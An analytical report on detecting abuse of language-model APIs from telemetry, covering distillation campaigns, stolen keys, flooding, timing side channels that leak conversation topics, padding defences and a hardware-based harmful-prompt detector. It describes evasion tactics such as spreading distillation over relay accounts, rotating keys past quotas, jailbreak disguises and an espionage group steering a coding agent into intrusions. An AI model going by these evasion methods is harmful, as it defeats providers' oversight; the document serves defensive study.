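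Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, analysed 2.2 million requests from three hours on the commercial platform Chutes. The one-hour test windows contained between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts. If similar numbers of accounts sent all the traffic, they averaged between about 240 and 460 requests an hour, while Alibaba's accounts averaged about 36 an hour at their peak. A few very heavy accounts probably raise the Chutes average considerably, and nobody has checked whether all the accounts were honest. Even so, a provider that suspended every account as busy as Alibaba's would probably lose many of its best customers.

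Flooding is easier to see. In a sample that Lee published, with one simulated session for each type of abuse, the flooding session has 382 requests about half a second apart, while the other sessions have between 5 and 28 requests. But a customer testing whether a new product can handle heavy traffic, or a program with a faulty retry loop, would produce much the same pattern.

Some abuse produces high message counts that are unrelated to how it does harm. Anthropic found a studio that used Claude to play thousands of invented people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day, to at least 25,000 people. An honest companion app with that many users could have the same counts. Reading single exchanges would have helped little, because the instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary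 role-play app.

Stolen or exposed access can begin with very few requests. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four internet-facing decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own server, but had no model behind them. In 84 days, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. The median address sent a decoy two or three requests, while the busiest sent 63,690.

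About 79% of the requests were only for the server's software version or list of models. Another 19% were attempts to use a model, and more than half of those contained simple arithmetic, such as multiplying 7 by 8. Elzer and colleagues think these prompts were probably meant to test whether the server worked and which model it ran. A thief might test a stolen key in the same way, but legitimate monitoring software also sends requests every few minutes to check whether a service is up. A session of two requests also has only one gap between requests, so the variation in gaps can't be measured.

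The decoys required no key, and some of their visitors were legitimate scanners that catalogue the internet, so they are better evidence about people looking for free access than about people using it. Pillar Security's honeypots, whose results Lee cites, recorded about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days. Attackers took nine minutes to go from obtaining a credential to first using it, which leaves little time to establish what normal use of a new key looks like.

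### Total tokens and the output-to-input ratio

A distiller wants answers, so one might expect short prompts and long outputs, and some real campaigns fit that pattern. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added to each request a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer. This lengthens the output and, if the fixed text comes first in the prompt, also raises the cached token count.

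Other steps in the same business have quite different ratios. Zhipu sent captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it up for training, which probably produces an output about as long as the input. DeepSeek, in the campaign disclosed in February, had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which means reading a lot and writing little. With invented lengths, the three tasks might look like this:

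| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Output-to-input ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting an answer with its reasoning | 200 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Cleaning captured reasoning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Grading an answer | 2,200 | 20 | 0.009 |

Distillation therefore has no typical ratio, and Lee's comparison of the two accounts does not give one. Ordinary use can also produce each of these ratios. Someone drafting stories gets long outputs from short prompts, a translator gets outputs about as long as the inputs, and a company sorting customer complaints into categories gets one word per complaint. Coding agents have low ratios because they resend a growing history at every step.

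Token counts are more useful for detecting flooding. An attacker can exhaust a server by sending enormous prompts or by asking for an answer that never ends, and Elzer and colleagues recorded attempts of both kinds. Enormous prompts make the ratio of output to input tokens very low, endless answers make it very high, and both push token counts towards the service's limits. An honest customer who loads an entire codebase into each prompt can also come close to the input limit, so the evidence of abuse is stronger if the account does this hundreds of times a minute.

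When a key is stolen, the best comparison is with the account's own past usage. The owner usually keeps working, so the account's token count includes both the owner's use and the thief's. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026), thieves copied login sessions from infected computers and used up the victims' quotas. A sudden rise in usage would be visible without reading any text, but it could also mean that the owner had launched a product or shared the key with a colleague.

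A rise in use is harder to notice if the thief uses little compared with the owner. In one case in Anthropic's September report, an attacker used a company's stolen key for about three weeks, for work that included attacking other organisations and programming the attacker's own shop for stolen payment cards. The report doesn't give the number of tokens used or compare it with the company's normal use.

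### The time between requests

Most scripts wait for each whole answer before they send the next request, which Khilar calls a closed loop. If answers take 5, 12 and 30 seconds and the script always pauses for half a second to save them, the gaps between requests are 5.5, 12.5 and 30.5 seconds. Subtracting the duration of each answer from these gaps leaves three identical pauses.

People need time to read an answer and think, so their pauses are longer and more varied than a script's. This difference is the strongest reason to expect timing to separate scripts from people, and it holds whether the answers are short or long. But it only identifies automation, which is not always abuse. Batch jobs and coding agents also run in closed loops, although an agent's pauses vary with the tools it calls. Khilar's tests included a legitimate company that spreads one queue of jobs over ten of its own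 keys, because such a company "looks exactly like a campaign".

Relays, by contrast, forward requests whenever their own users send them, so an account can show a mixture of human pauses, agent activity and idle time. In the Moonshot and DeepSeek relays, the requests came from real customers who, according to Anthropic, were probably unaware that their requests were going to Claude. Their timing was therefore not artificial, and a detector could not identify the relays by looking for artificial timing.

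Lee's sample of single sessions gives an idea of how the simulator treats other types of abuse.

| Simulated session | Requests | Mean gap | Standard deviation of gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 6 | 22.7 s | 14.9 s |
| Distillation | 28 | 3.8 s | 15.5 s |
| Stolen-key use | 26 | 8.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Flooding | 382 | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Bot account | 17 | 2.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Agent misuse | 18 | 3.7 s | 0.6 s |
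| Data extraction | 23 | 12.7 s | 3.0 s |
| Harmful request | 9 | 3.6 s | 11.0 s |
| Jailbreaking | 5 | 30.1 s | 11.3 s |

The sample has only one session per type, so it can't show how often these patterns occur, but it does show that the expected differences can be absent. The distillation session has a slightly larger spread than the benign one, although a small spread was expected to be the main sign of distillation. The jailbreaking session has a few requests half a minute apart, as you would expect from someone typing. The bot account and the misused agent have the steady gaps that people associate with machines, but a harmless script that checks the weather every two seconds would have them too.

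Better evidence on pace comes from a real case that Lee cites, an espionage operation that made several requests a second. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and traced it to a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had manipulated the coding tool Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 organisations. According to Lee, people intervened at only four to six points.

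A single closed loop can't send several requests a second unless the answers are extremely short. If each answer takes 6.4 seconds, as in the invented request from earlier, two requests a second means about 13 are in progress at once. At that pace, many loops must have been running in parallel, which rules out one person typing. The sender could still be a developer with a dozen coding agents working on different parts of a program, which was unusual in 2025 but no longer is.

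Automated activity can also be slow. The addresses that returned to Elzer and colleagues' decoys typically did so every few minutes, and most of that activity was automated. A rule that labels short gaps as automated and long gaps as human would misclassify these visitors.

### Hours of activity and session duration

People sleep, so an account that sends requests in every hour of the day for a week is almost certainly not one person at a keyboard. It could be a distillation script, but it could also be an API key built into a product with customers on several continents, or an agent that somebody leaves working overnight. Lee includes the daily rhythm among the useful signals but gives no hours for the distiller or the power user.

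A relay's activity spans the working hours of everyone who uses it. In Anthropic's September report, one account registered with a randomly generated address served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Round-the-clock activity might have revealed that several people were sharing the account, but that customer's hour of use would have looked like any scientist's work on a deadline.

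Time of day is more informative for stolen keys because the provider can compare it with the owner's habits. If a company's requests have always come between nine and six in Chicago, a run of requests at three in the morning is worth investigating, though the cause may be a nightly batch job or a new colleague in India. If the thief lives in the owner's time zone, or the owner's software already runs all night, time of day won't reveal the theft.

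The date when a customer switches models can also be a sign of abuse. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A log without text can record such a switch if the customer chose the model. But many honest developers also try a new model on its first day, so the timing helped mainly because Anthropic could compare it with MiniMax's public product plans.

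Session duration is a weak signal, partly because it depends on how long a pause the provider treats as the end of a session. With the 30-minute limit that Elzer and colleagues used, a script that runs all night produces one eight-hour session, while a person's day breaks into several sessions. A coding agent on a long task also produces one long session. Some abusive sessions are short, such as Lee's distillation sessions, which last about a minute and a half.

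A provider may learn more by watching an account for longer, but the early days may not help. Lee's simulated campaigns begin with a setup phase of one to five days, then a warm-up averaging seven days, during which the accounts imitate casual users. The active phase then has a median length of about 33 days. These durations are also assumptions, but a patient operator could easily do the same, and no measurement from those first days would reveal the abuse.

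### Refusals

A customer who wants as many answers as possible soon reaches the quota. Some client software uses one key until the service returns a "too many requests" error, then switches to the next key. Each key's record therefore shows a burst of requests, a refusal and then a period with no requests. In one of Khilar's simulations, these bursts contained about 15 requests.

Honest customers also reach their quotas, such as when a product becomes popular overnight. Some want the same software as abusers, and users of open-source clients have asked for automatic key rotation to avoid being blocked. A distiller with enough accounts can also avoid being refused at all. Moonshot's relay, at six requests per account per day, would have stayed far below most limits.

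Refusals by the model would be better evidence of jailbreaking and of attempts to extract hidden reasoning. In Anthropic's report, one AI developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal its reasoning, and most failed. A long run of failures would stand out in a log, but a refusal count is not content-free, because whether the model refuses depends on the text.

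Quota refusals can also depend on the text. 许 (2026) writes in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report, that Anthropic now sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Such an account will reach its quota more often because a classifier flagged its prompts. A detector trained on these logs might appear to identify distillation from quota refusals when it has only learned to reproduce the classifier's decisions.

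The same caution applies to Anthropic's recent successes. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. According to 许, the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack, and one classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. But that classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, so its accuracy doesn't show how well detectors that use only counts and gaps would work. Anthropic also uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts linked to proxy networks, but it has not published how accurate this method is.

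Honest customers sometimes lose their accounts. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of violations. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one in nine of those appealed. The figures don't show which detection methods caused the mistakes, and many people who were wrongly banned may never have appealed.

The table matches each type of abuse with the measurement from a single account that seems most likely to help detect it. Distillation has two rows because direct harvesting and relaying leave very different records.

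| Type of abuse | Most useful measurement | Honest lookalike | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation by direct harvesting | Requests per day, with short pauses after answers | Batch jobs, benchmark tests, coding agents | Moderate for volume, from real campaign totals; weak for gaps, which are simulated |
| Distillation through a relay | Activity at all hours, if many users share an account | Products with customers in many countries | Weak; real totals per account can look ordinary |
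| Stolen-key use | Change from the owner's usual tokens and hours | New product, new colleague, overnight job | Weak; real incidents, but no published session logs |
| Flooding | Requests per minute, total tokens, quota refusals | Load tests, faulty retry loops | Moderate; clear mechanism and real attempts against decoys, but few measurements |
| Bot accounts | Nearly constant gaps | Monitoring software, scheduled jobs | Weak; simulated |
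| Agent misuse | Several requests per second | Developers running many coding agents | Moderate for pace, from one real campaign; weak for telling attackers from developers |
| Data extraction | Steady gaps, perhaps | Any simple script | Very weak; one simulated session |
| Jailbreaking | Refusals by the model, which depend on the text | Curious users, safety researchers | Weak; real failed attempts to extract reasoning, but no comparison with honest users |
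| Harmful requests | None known | Scientists, companion apps | Real cases in which the volume looked ordinary |

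## What do the timing and length of individual tokens reveal?

Harmful requests were the only kind of abuse for which no count or gap seemed useful, but those measurements treat each answer as a single block. A streamed answer also shows when each token appeared and, to anyone watching the network, the size of each piece. Researchers have shown that these timings and sizes carry information about the text. Most studied eavesdroppers who see only encrypted traffic, but a provider has the same timings without network noise.

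### What sets the pace of an answer

The model and the hardware determine the baseline time between tokens. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, gave identical prompts to 16 open models on one computer with a consumer graphics chip (GPU). The average time between tokens ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to 9.9 milliseconds for one with 9 billion. On the computer's ordinary processor, the averages were 20 to 140 milliseconds. Larger models were not always slower. A 3-billion-parameter Granite model from IBM took 7.2 milliseconds per token, longer than Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion.

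Other customers' requests also affect how quickly tokens arrive. For every new token, the GPU reads the key-value caches of all the requests in the batch from memory, so long conversations slow down short ones in the same batch. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found that the inter-token time of small test requests rose almost linearly with the share of cache memory in use. A customer who times their own answers can therefore estimate how full the server's cache memory is.

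Caching mainly affects the time to first token. According to *CacheProbe* (2026), this time can therefore reveal that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one, links the pace of the output to the text most directly. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) describes how the large model checks several drafted tokens in one pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own. As an invented example, suppose the small model drafts five tokens at 2 milliseconds each and the large model takes 20 milliseconds to check them, so a round takes 30 milliseconds. If the large model accepts all five, each token has taken 6 milliseconds. If it rejects the first, the round produces only one token. Predictable text, such as a list of numbers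 in order, therefore arrives faster than text that is hard to guess.

Carlini and Nasr looked for this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4 by timing the first 100 tokens of easy answers, such as counting to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. Preview versions of its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, were about 10% faster on the easy answers than on the harder ones, and the full release in April 2024 was twice as fast on the easy ones. Carlini and Nasr could not tell which technique OpenAI was using.

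| Influence | What it reflects | Timing it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and hardware | The server, though the customer may choose the model | All |
| Other requests in the batch | Other customers | All |
| Input length | The customer's prompt | Mainly time to first token |
| Reused prompt opening | Text shared with an earlier prompt | Time to first token |
| Speculative decoding | How predictable the answer is | Inter-token time |
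| Network | The route to the customer | Gaps measured at the customer's end |

The network can greatly change the gaps between packets. When Alhazbi and colleagues put the client in Sweden and the server in Qatar, the average gap was 57 to 176 milliseconds, or 13 to 21 times the gap between tokens at the server. Delay alone can't raise the average that much, because late packets still arrive at the rate the server sends them. The connection probably bundled many tokens into each packet.

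The table leaves out the customer's habits because a person and a script that send the same prompt to the same server will get the same spread of inter-token times. These times can therefore help identify an abuser only indirectly, through the text of the answer or the load the abuser puts on the server.

### What eavesdroppers could learn in 2024

Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its length. An encrypted packet is as long as the original text plus a small constant (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025, *Whisper Leak*). In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky showed that services that sent each token in its own packet revealed the number of characters in every token. A sequence of lengths such as 4, 5, 3, 1, 6 rules out most sentences, and the researchers trained a language model to write plausible sentences that fit the lengths.

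Carlini and Nasr used timing to tell whether a conversation was about medical symptoms or programming. They simulated these conversations on servers set up with five methods of speeding up generation, including speculative decoding. After ten messages, their classifiers picked the right topic between 89.5% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the method.

Carlini and Nasr found similar leaks in commercial services. By timing GPT-3.5, they could tell a request for the first 50 numbers from a request for 50 random numbers with 94.7% accuracy. On the ChatGPT website, they used timing and packet sizes to distinguish medical from programming questions, with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o from a single message. They also identified which of ten languages the answer used about 49% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

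Most of these tests had only two options, so guessing would have been right half the time, whereas real users can ask about anything. The timing patterns also went out of date for some models. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 worked for weeks and then did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. Accuracy declined gradually over the month for GPT-4 but stayed high for two Claude models.

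A third study from that year, *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024), used the number of tokens in the answer rather than individual token timings. An eavesdropper can estimate this number from the total duration because each token takes roughly the same time. The researchers had models translate sentences into 10 to 13 languages. They then identified the target language from the relative lengths of the two texts and the ratio of bytes to tokens, which depends on the language. Average precision was 77% to 83%, depending on the model, and was about the same when they estimated the token count from the response time.

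They also studied models that sort texts into classes and explain each decision. The models tended to explain some verdicts at greater length, so the length of an answer was a clue to its verdict. When the prompt contained examples with similarly uneven explanations, the true token count revealed GPT-4o's verdict 86.9% of the time, and timing the answer over the internet revealed it 74.7% of the time. The eavesdropper had to know what task the user was doing, but a provider's own staff might know that too. Even the plainest usage log contains the output token count, so it leaks the same information.

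### From two options to whole conversations

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out one sensitive topic among many. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, put each one to 28 commercial models 100 times, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sequence of packet sizes and the time between packets, then tested them on versions of the question that had not appeared in training.

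According to the paper's text, 17 of the 28 models had a best classifier with an AUPRC above 0.98, but its results table shows only 12. Guessing would score about 0.5 on this mixture. The table below gives the best score with each kind of data for six of the models.

| Model and host | Sizes and timing | Sizes only | Timing only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.643 |
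| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4.1 nano (Microsoft) | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.912 | 0.801 | 0.800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.834 |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 0.712 | 0.705 | 0.677 |

Packet size carries most of the information for the models that leak most. Timing alone scored between 0.46 and 0.85 across all models and classifiers, averaging about 0.7. Timing mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time and so revealed little through the length of individual tokens.

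McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find at least a fifth of these conversations without any false alarms. The test was too small to establish this. Even if the classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, there would be 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations and 0.2 correct alarms per conversation about the topic, so about 7% of alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively.

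The target questions were also very similar. Many were variants of "Is money laundering illegal?", which a model will answer in much the same way each time, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise one particular answer more than a topic.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used broader material in *NETECHO* and tried to recover the conversations themselves. They collected 10,000 samples each from a medical and a legal dataset, and their classifiers identified the topic with around 90% accuracy. Their full system then looked up known conversations with similar traffic and used language models to write text that fit the observed pattern. On average, it recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation. They report a 95% success rate, but a reconstruction only had to be at least 50% similar in meaning to the original to count as a success. The eavesdropper also needs access to the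 same application to collect examples in advance.

### Padding, batching and a steady pace

Providers can hide these patterns by padding each piece of the answer with filler of random length, sending several tokens together (batching), or mixing in fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or measured all three defences on GPT-4o mini, testing padding on live traffic and simulating the other two on recorded traffic. GPT-4o mini leaked heavily, and batching protected it unusually poorly.

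| Defence | Host | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random padding | Microsoft | 0.975 | 0.929 |
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 0.982 | 0.948 |
| Fake packets | OpenAI | 0.981 | 0.933 |

For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk. But the classifiers still reached 0.99 on two of Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent more than four tokens at a time. Adding fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic.

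Cloudflare introduced random padding in March 2024, after the work on token lengths. OpenAI and xAI followed in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, after McDonald and Bar Or warned them. Other providers declined to act or did not reply. McDonald and Bar Or judged that the padding they tested probably left little practical risk from current attacks, although better attacks could change that.

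Zhang, Wu and colleagues examined seven common ways of building an application on a language model and found full defences in only one. They found that OpenAI padded answers in its web chatbot but not those sent through its programming interface. Developers who build on somebody else's model often can't add padding without changing how answers are streamed. McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI pads streamed responses generally, so the two studies may describe its service at different times.

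Padding every token to the same length also fails to hide how many tokens a server releases at once. With speculative decoding, one packet may carry five accepted tokens and the next only one. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) reports that these differences still identified prompts with more than 50% accuracy after such padding. A survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), cites accuracy above 90% for a similar attack and notes that such attacks use packet sizes and the boundaries between rounds, so information leaks through more than elapsed time.

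Delaying the first token to hide a cache hit can backfire. If the server keeps generating tokens during the delay, they then arrive in a burst, and the size of the burst reveals how long they were held. *Mirage* (2026) therefore calls simple padding of the first token unsafe and proposes shifting the timing of the whole stream. To spare ordinary users, it holds back groups of answers only when many requests are probing the same prompt prefix.

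The most thorough defence is for the server to send one token at fixed intervals, or an empty message if no token is ready. Carlini and Nasr calculated from GPT-4o's traffic that an interval of 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase the traffic by 50% to 300%. An interval of 80 milliseconds would increase the traffic by less than 10% and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. Fixed intervals hide the gaps between tokens, but they don't hide the total length of the answer unless the server keeps sending empty messages after the answer has ended.

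These defences protect the connection but do not change the provider's own records. A server that pads its packets still has access to the timing and length of each token it produced. Padding therefore does not hinder an abuse detector that runs on the server, but it also does not help customers who worry about what the provider stores.

### How much of the content a provider keeps by keeping the timings

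Inter-token times fit the definition of content-free telemetry, but they reveal some of the content. Khilar, whose own detector relies on timing, cites the work on token lengths and concludes that timing and content "are not independent". A provider therefore can't assume that a log is harmless because it holds only numbers, whether or not the law counts those numbers as personal data.

A more detailed log reveals more about the text. Weiss and colleagues showed that a list of every token's length is close to a transcript. A list of every token's timing reveals much less, and a single average for the whole answer reveals even less because it hides where the fast and slow stretches were. The average also depends on server load as well as the text, but a provider can largely remove the effect of load by comparing the answer with others generated in the same batch. The remaining variation comes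 mostly from the share of drafted tokens that the large model accepted, which depends on the text.

In principle, a provider could use token timings to flag sensitive topics without reading any prompts. It would have an advantage over an eavesdropper because it knows which model is answering, how many tokens each packet holds, and how busy the server is. It could also train a classifier on traffic from its own test prompts. Customers who had forbidden it to read their prompts would have good reason to object, because the classifier's purpose would be to find out what they were writing about.

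Recognising a topic is also very different from recognising abuse. None of the 100 target questions in the money-laundering test was abusive. A law student or a bank's compliance officer might ask them, while somebody who wanted to launder money would be more likely to ask how to do it. A classifier with a perfect score on that test would therefore have flagged 10,000 innocent requests.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing abuse detection in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts to ten open models 100 times each and recorded the encrypted traffic. The prompts fell into six equal categories, including summarising, writing code, mathematical reasoning and adversarial requests. A classifier that used packet sizes, directions, timing and bursts identified the category with an average accuracy of 76.7%, against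 16.7% for guessing. That average covers all six categories, so it does not show how often the classifier detected adversarial requests. With only ten prompts in each category, the result is also weak evidence of how the classifier would handle an attacker's new wording.

The same study recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and bargaining. The classifier identified the task with up to 90.7% accuracy, and could still identify tasks from a single agent's traffic. This suggests that longer jobs leave clearer traces than single answers. However, none of the ten tasks was an attack, and all the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server.

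No public study appears to show that inter-token time alone can separate abusive customers from benign ones. The studies with positive results inferred topics, languages, tasks or models, and most of them used packet sizes as well as timing.

### Recognising a model by its rhythm

Alhazbi and colleagues tried to identify which model was answering. Simple averages no longer distinguished the small models over the connection between Sweden and Qatar, and a neural network given the raw packet data memorised its training examples. So they calculated 36 features from packet sizes and the gaps between packets, such as the burst rate, the regularity of the gaps and the correlation between size and time. Trained on these features, the network generalised to new data. They also tested it on ten commercial models on a different day, from a different network and through a virtual private network, and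 report that it remained accurate. Pouryousef and colleagues later identified ten open models with 97.7% accuracy, also using packet sizes and timing together.

Identifying a model from the timing of its tokens doesn't help a provider find abusers. The provider already knows which of its models wrote each answer, and a model's token timing is the same for honest and abusive users.

The method could help detect a relay from the answers it sends its customers. Alhazbi and colleagues imagine a company that sells access to what it calls its own model but secretly forwards every request to a better-known one. Anthropic's account of Moonshot describes much the same arrangement. A suspicious customer, or a provider that opened an account with the relay, could compare the rhythm of the answers with that of known models. The comparison would produce a lead about the company but would not identify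 the accounts it was using. It would fail if the relay collected each answer before passing it on, or released the tokens at a steady pace. Alhazbi and colleagues assume that a relay would avoid such delays because slower answers would make its customers suspicious.

### Slow answers as a sign of flooding

Timings may not reveal flooding, an attack meant to slow a service down. Wang, Fan and colleagues found that one common form, in which the attacker sends prompts that make the model write extremely long answers, often fails to slow the service. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on one GPU with 16 requests in progress at a time. Even when 50% to 75% of the requests were malicious, the time to first token for other users hardly changed. They report that total latency rose by 3% to 5.7%, but also that it rose from 7 to 8 seconds, which would be about 14%.

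Older systems finished a batch of requests only when its longest answer was complete, so one endless answer delayed every other request in the batch. Current systems can change the batch after every token, so short requests can join, finish and leave while a long one continues. The attacker therefore mostly slows down their own answer.

This protection lasts until the server's memory is full. New requests then have to wait, and the server may drop half-finished ones and restart them. Wang, Fan and colleagues designed an attack that tries to fill the memory, and compared it with three earlier attacks. The table gives their results for the Qwen model.

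| Attack | Mean time to first token | 99th percentile | Time per output token | Attack requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.15 s | 0.27 s | 35 ms | 0 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s | 0.24 s | 48 ms | 4,613 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s | 11.9 s | 80 ms | 529 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s | 58.1 s | 114 ms | 295 |
| New attack, plain prompts | 11.05 s | 400 s | 194 ms | 180 |
| New attack with ExtendAttack | 35.95 s | 409 s | 182 ms | 73 |

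An attack that sent 4,613 requests left the time to first token slightly shorter than before, while one that sent 73 requests increased it 240-fold. Latency therefore becomes a strong sign of an attack only after the memory fills up. ExtendAttack, an earlier attack, also raised the average time to first token on a Gemma model from 0.13 to 10.55 seconds.

The time per output token is the better early sign, since it rose by more than a third even under Engorgio. But a surge of legitimate requests with long documents would fill the memory in the same way. The delay also appears in the records of all the customers on the server, most of whom did not cause it. To find the account responsible, the provider needs the input and output token counts, which show who is using the memory. A limit on the number of requests would probably have missed the most harmful attack in the table, although it would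 have caught the least harmful one.

### Which parts of the model were active

*ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that separates harmful from harmless prompts using only hardware measurements. It is designed for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. For every token, a router in the layer picks a few experts to process it, so different prompts use different experts.

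RouteScan does not measure time. It records how many GPU threads, or parallel strands of computation, each expert uses during prefill. In tests on one model, this number rose in exact proportion to the number of tokens that the router had sent to the expert. RouteScan divides each expert's number by the total for its layer, so a long prompt doesn't stand out merely because it is long. If *p* stands for an expert's share, the detector also calculates

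effective number of experts = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Suppose a layer has eight experts and a prompt uses four of them. The effective number of experts is 4 if the work is split equally, but only about 1.2 if one does 97% of it and the others do 1% each. RouteScan combines the shares with four such summaries for each layer, selects the features that behave consistently across several training datasets, and feeds them to logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted evidence.

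Lv and colleagues took harmful prompts from public safety benchmarks and made a benign version of each by replacing only the dangerous words. Ordinary telemetry would be almost useless here, because both prompts in a pair have similar lengths and come with no history. For each test, the researchers trained the detector on all the benchmarks except one and tested it on the one left out. The table gives the AUROC for each test and the range of accuracy across the four tests at a fixed threshold.

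| Model | GPU | AdvBench | StrongREJECT | CatHarmfulQA | HarmBench | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | A6000 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.987 | 88.8–95.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5880 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 90.8–95.8% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | A6000 | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.951 | 0.982 | 88.2–94.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5880 | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 88.1–92.5% |
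| OLMoE | A6000 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 0.919 | 0.985 | 84.6–94.0% |
| OLMoE | 5880 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.934 | 0.991 | 87.0–98.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | A6000 | 0.996 | 0.983 | 0.928 | 0.988 | 85.4–93.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 5880 | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.927 | 0.988 | 85.6–95.5% |

The tests that produced these high scores contained as many harmful prompts as benign ones. For DeepSeek on the A6000, the published accuracy and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on HarmBench together imply that the detector flagged every harmful prompt and 22.5% of the benign ones. At those rates, if one prompt in a hundred were harmful, about 4% of the prompts it flagged would be harmful. The detector may wrongly flag fewer ordinary prompts than it did benign test prompts, which were written to resemble harmful ones, and a provider could raise the threshold. Lv and colleagues did not test the detector on ordinary traffic.

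They also tested it on jailbreaks. They trained it on plain harmful prompts and on prompts disguised by a program called AutoDAN, then added two disguises to the test that were not in the training data, PAIR and CodeChameleon. The ranges cover two models, two GPUs and two sets of training prompts.

| Disguise | Seen in training? | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 1.000 | 92.1–99.5% |
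| PAIR | No | 0.954–1.000 | 84.7–99.5% |
| CodeChameleon | No | 0.971–1.000 | 92.1–98.6% |

The benign prompts in this test were not disguised, so the detector could have scored well by recognizing the disguise itself, such as an elaborate role-play or a block of code. It might also flag a novelist or a programmer who wrote in a similar style. A fairer test would disguise harmless requests in the same ways.

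Lv and colleagues present the measurements as a way to audit a model without seeing what its users write, and they tested how much of that text a snooper could recover. Using prompts made from synthetic medical notes, they trained a system to reconstruct the text from the thread counts. It recovered none of the exact names, dates or clinical values, and its output shared few words with the originals. A separate classifier for identifying prompts about cancer reached an AUROC of 0.746 on kinds of scenario absent from its training data. For severe illness and recent illness, results on such scenarios were no better than guessing.

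The thread counts hide the wording fairly well against these attacks, but they reveal something about the subject, which the detector needs in order to recognize harmful prompts. The router chooses experts using the model's internal representation of the prompt, and the thread counts add up those choices. The counts are therefore an imprecise summary of the text, much like an embedding, and belong with safety scores and perplexity. RouteScan is evidence that a detector can work without showing anyone the prompt, but the detector still relies on information about the prompt's content.

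## How do summary statistics turn a session into evidence?

Sessions vary widely in length. In Lee's published sample of simulated sessions, the shortest has 4 gaps between requests and the longest has 381. Most classifiers need the same number of inputs for every session, so detectors usually replace the list of gaps with a fixed set of summary statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation.

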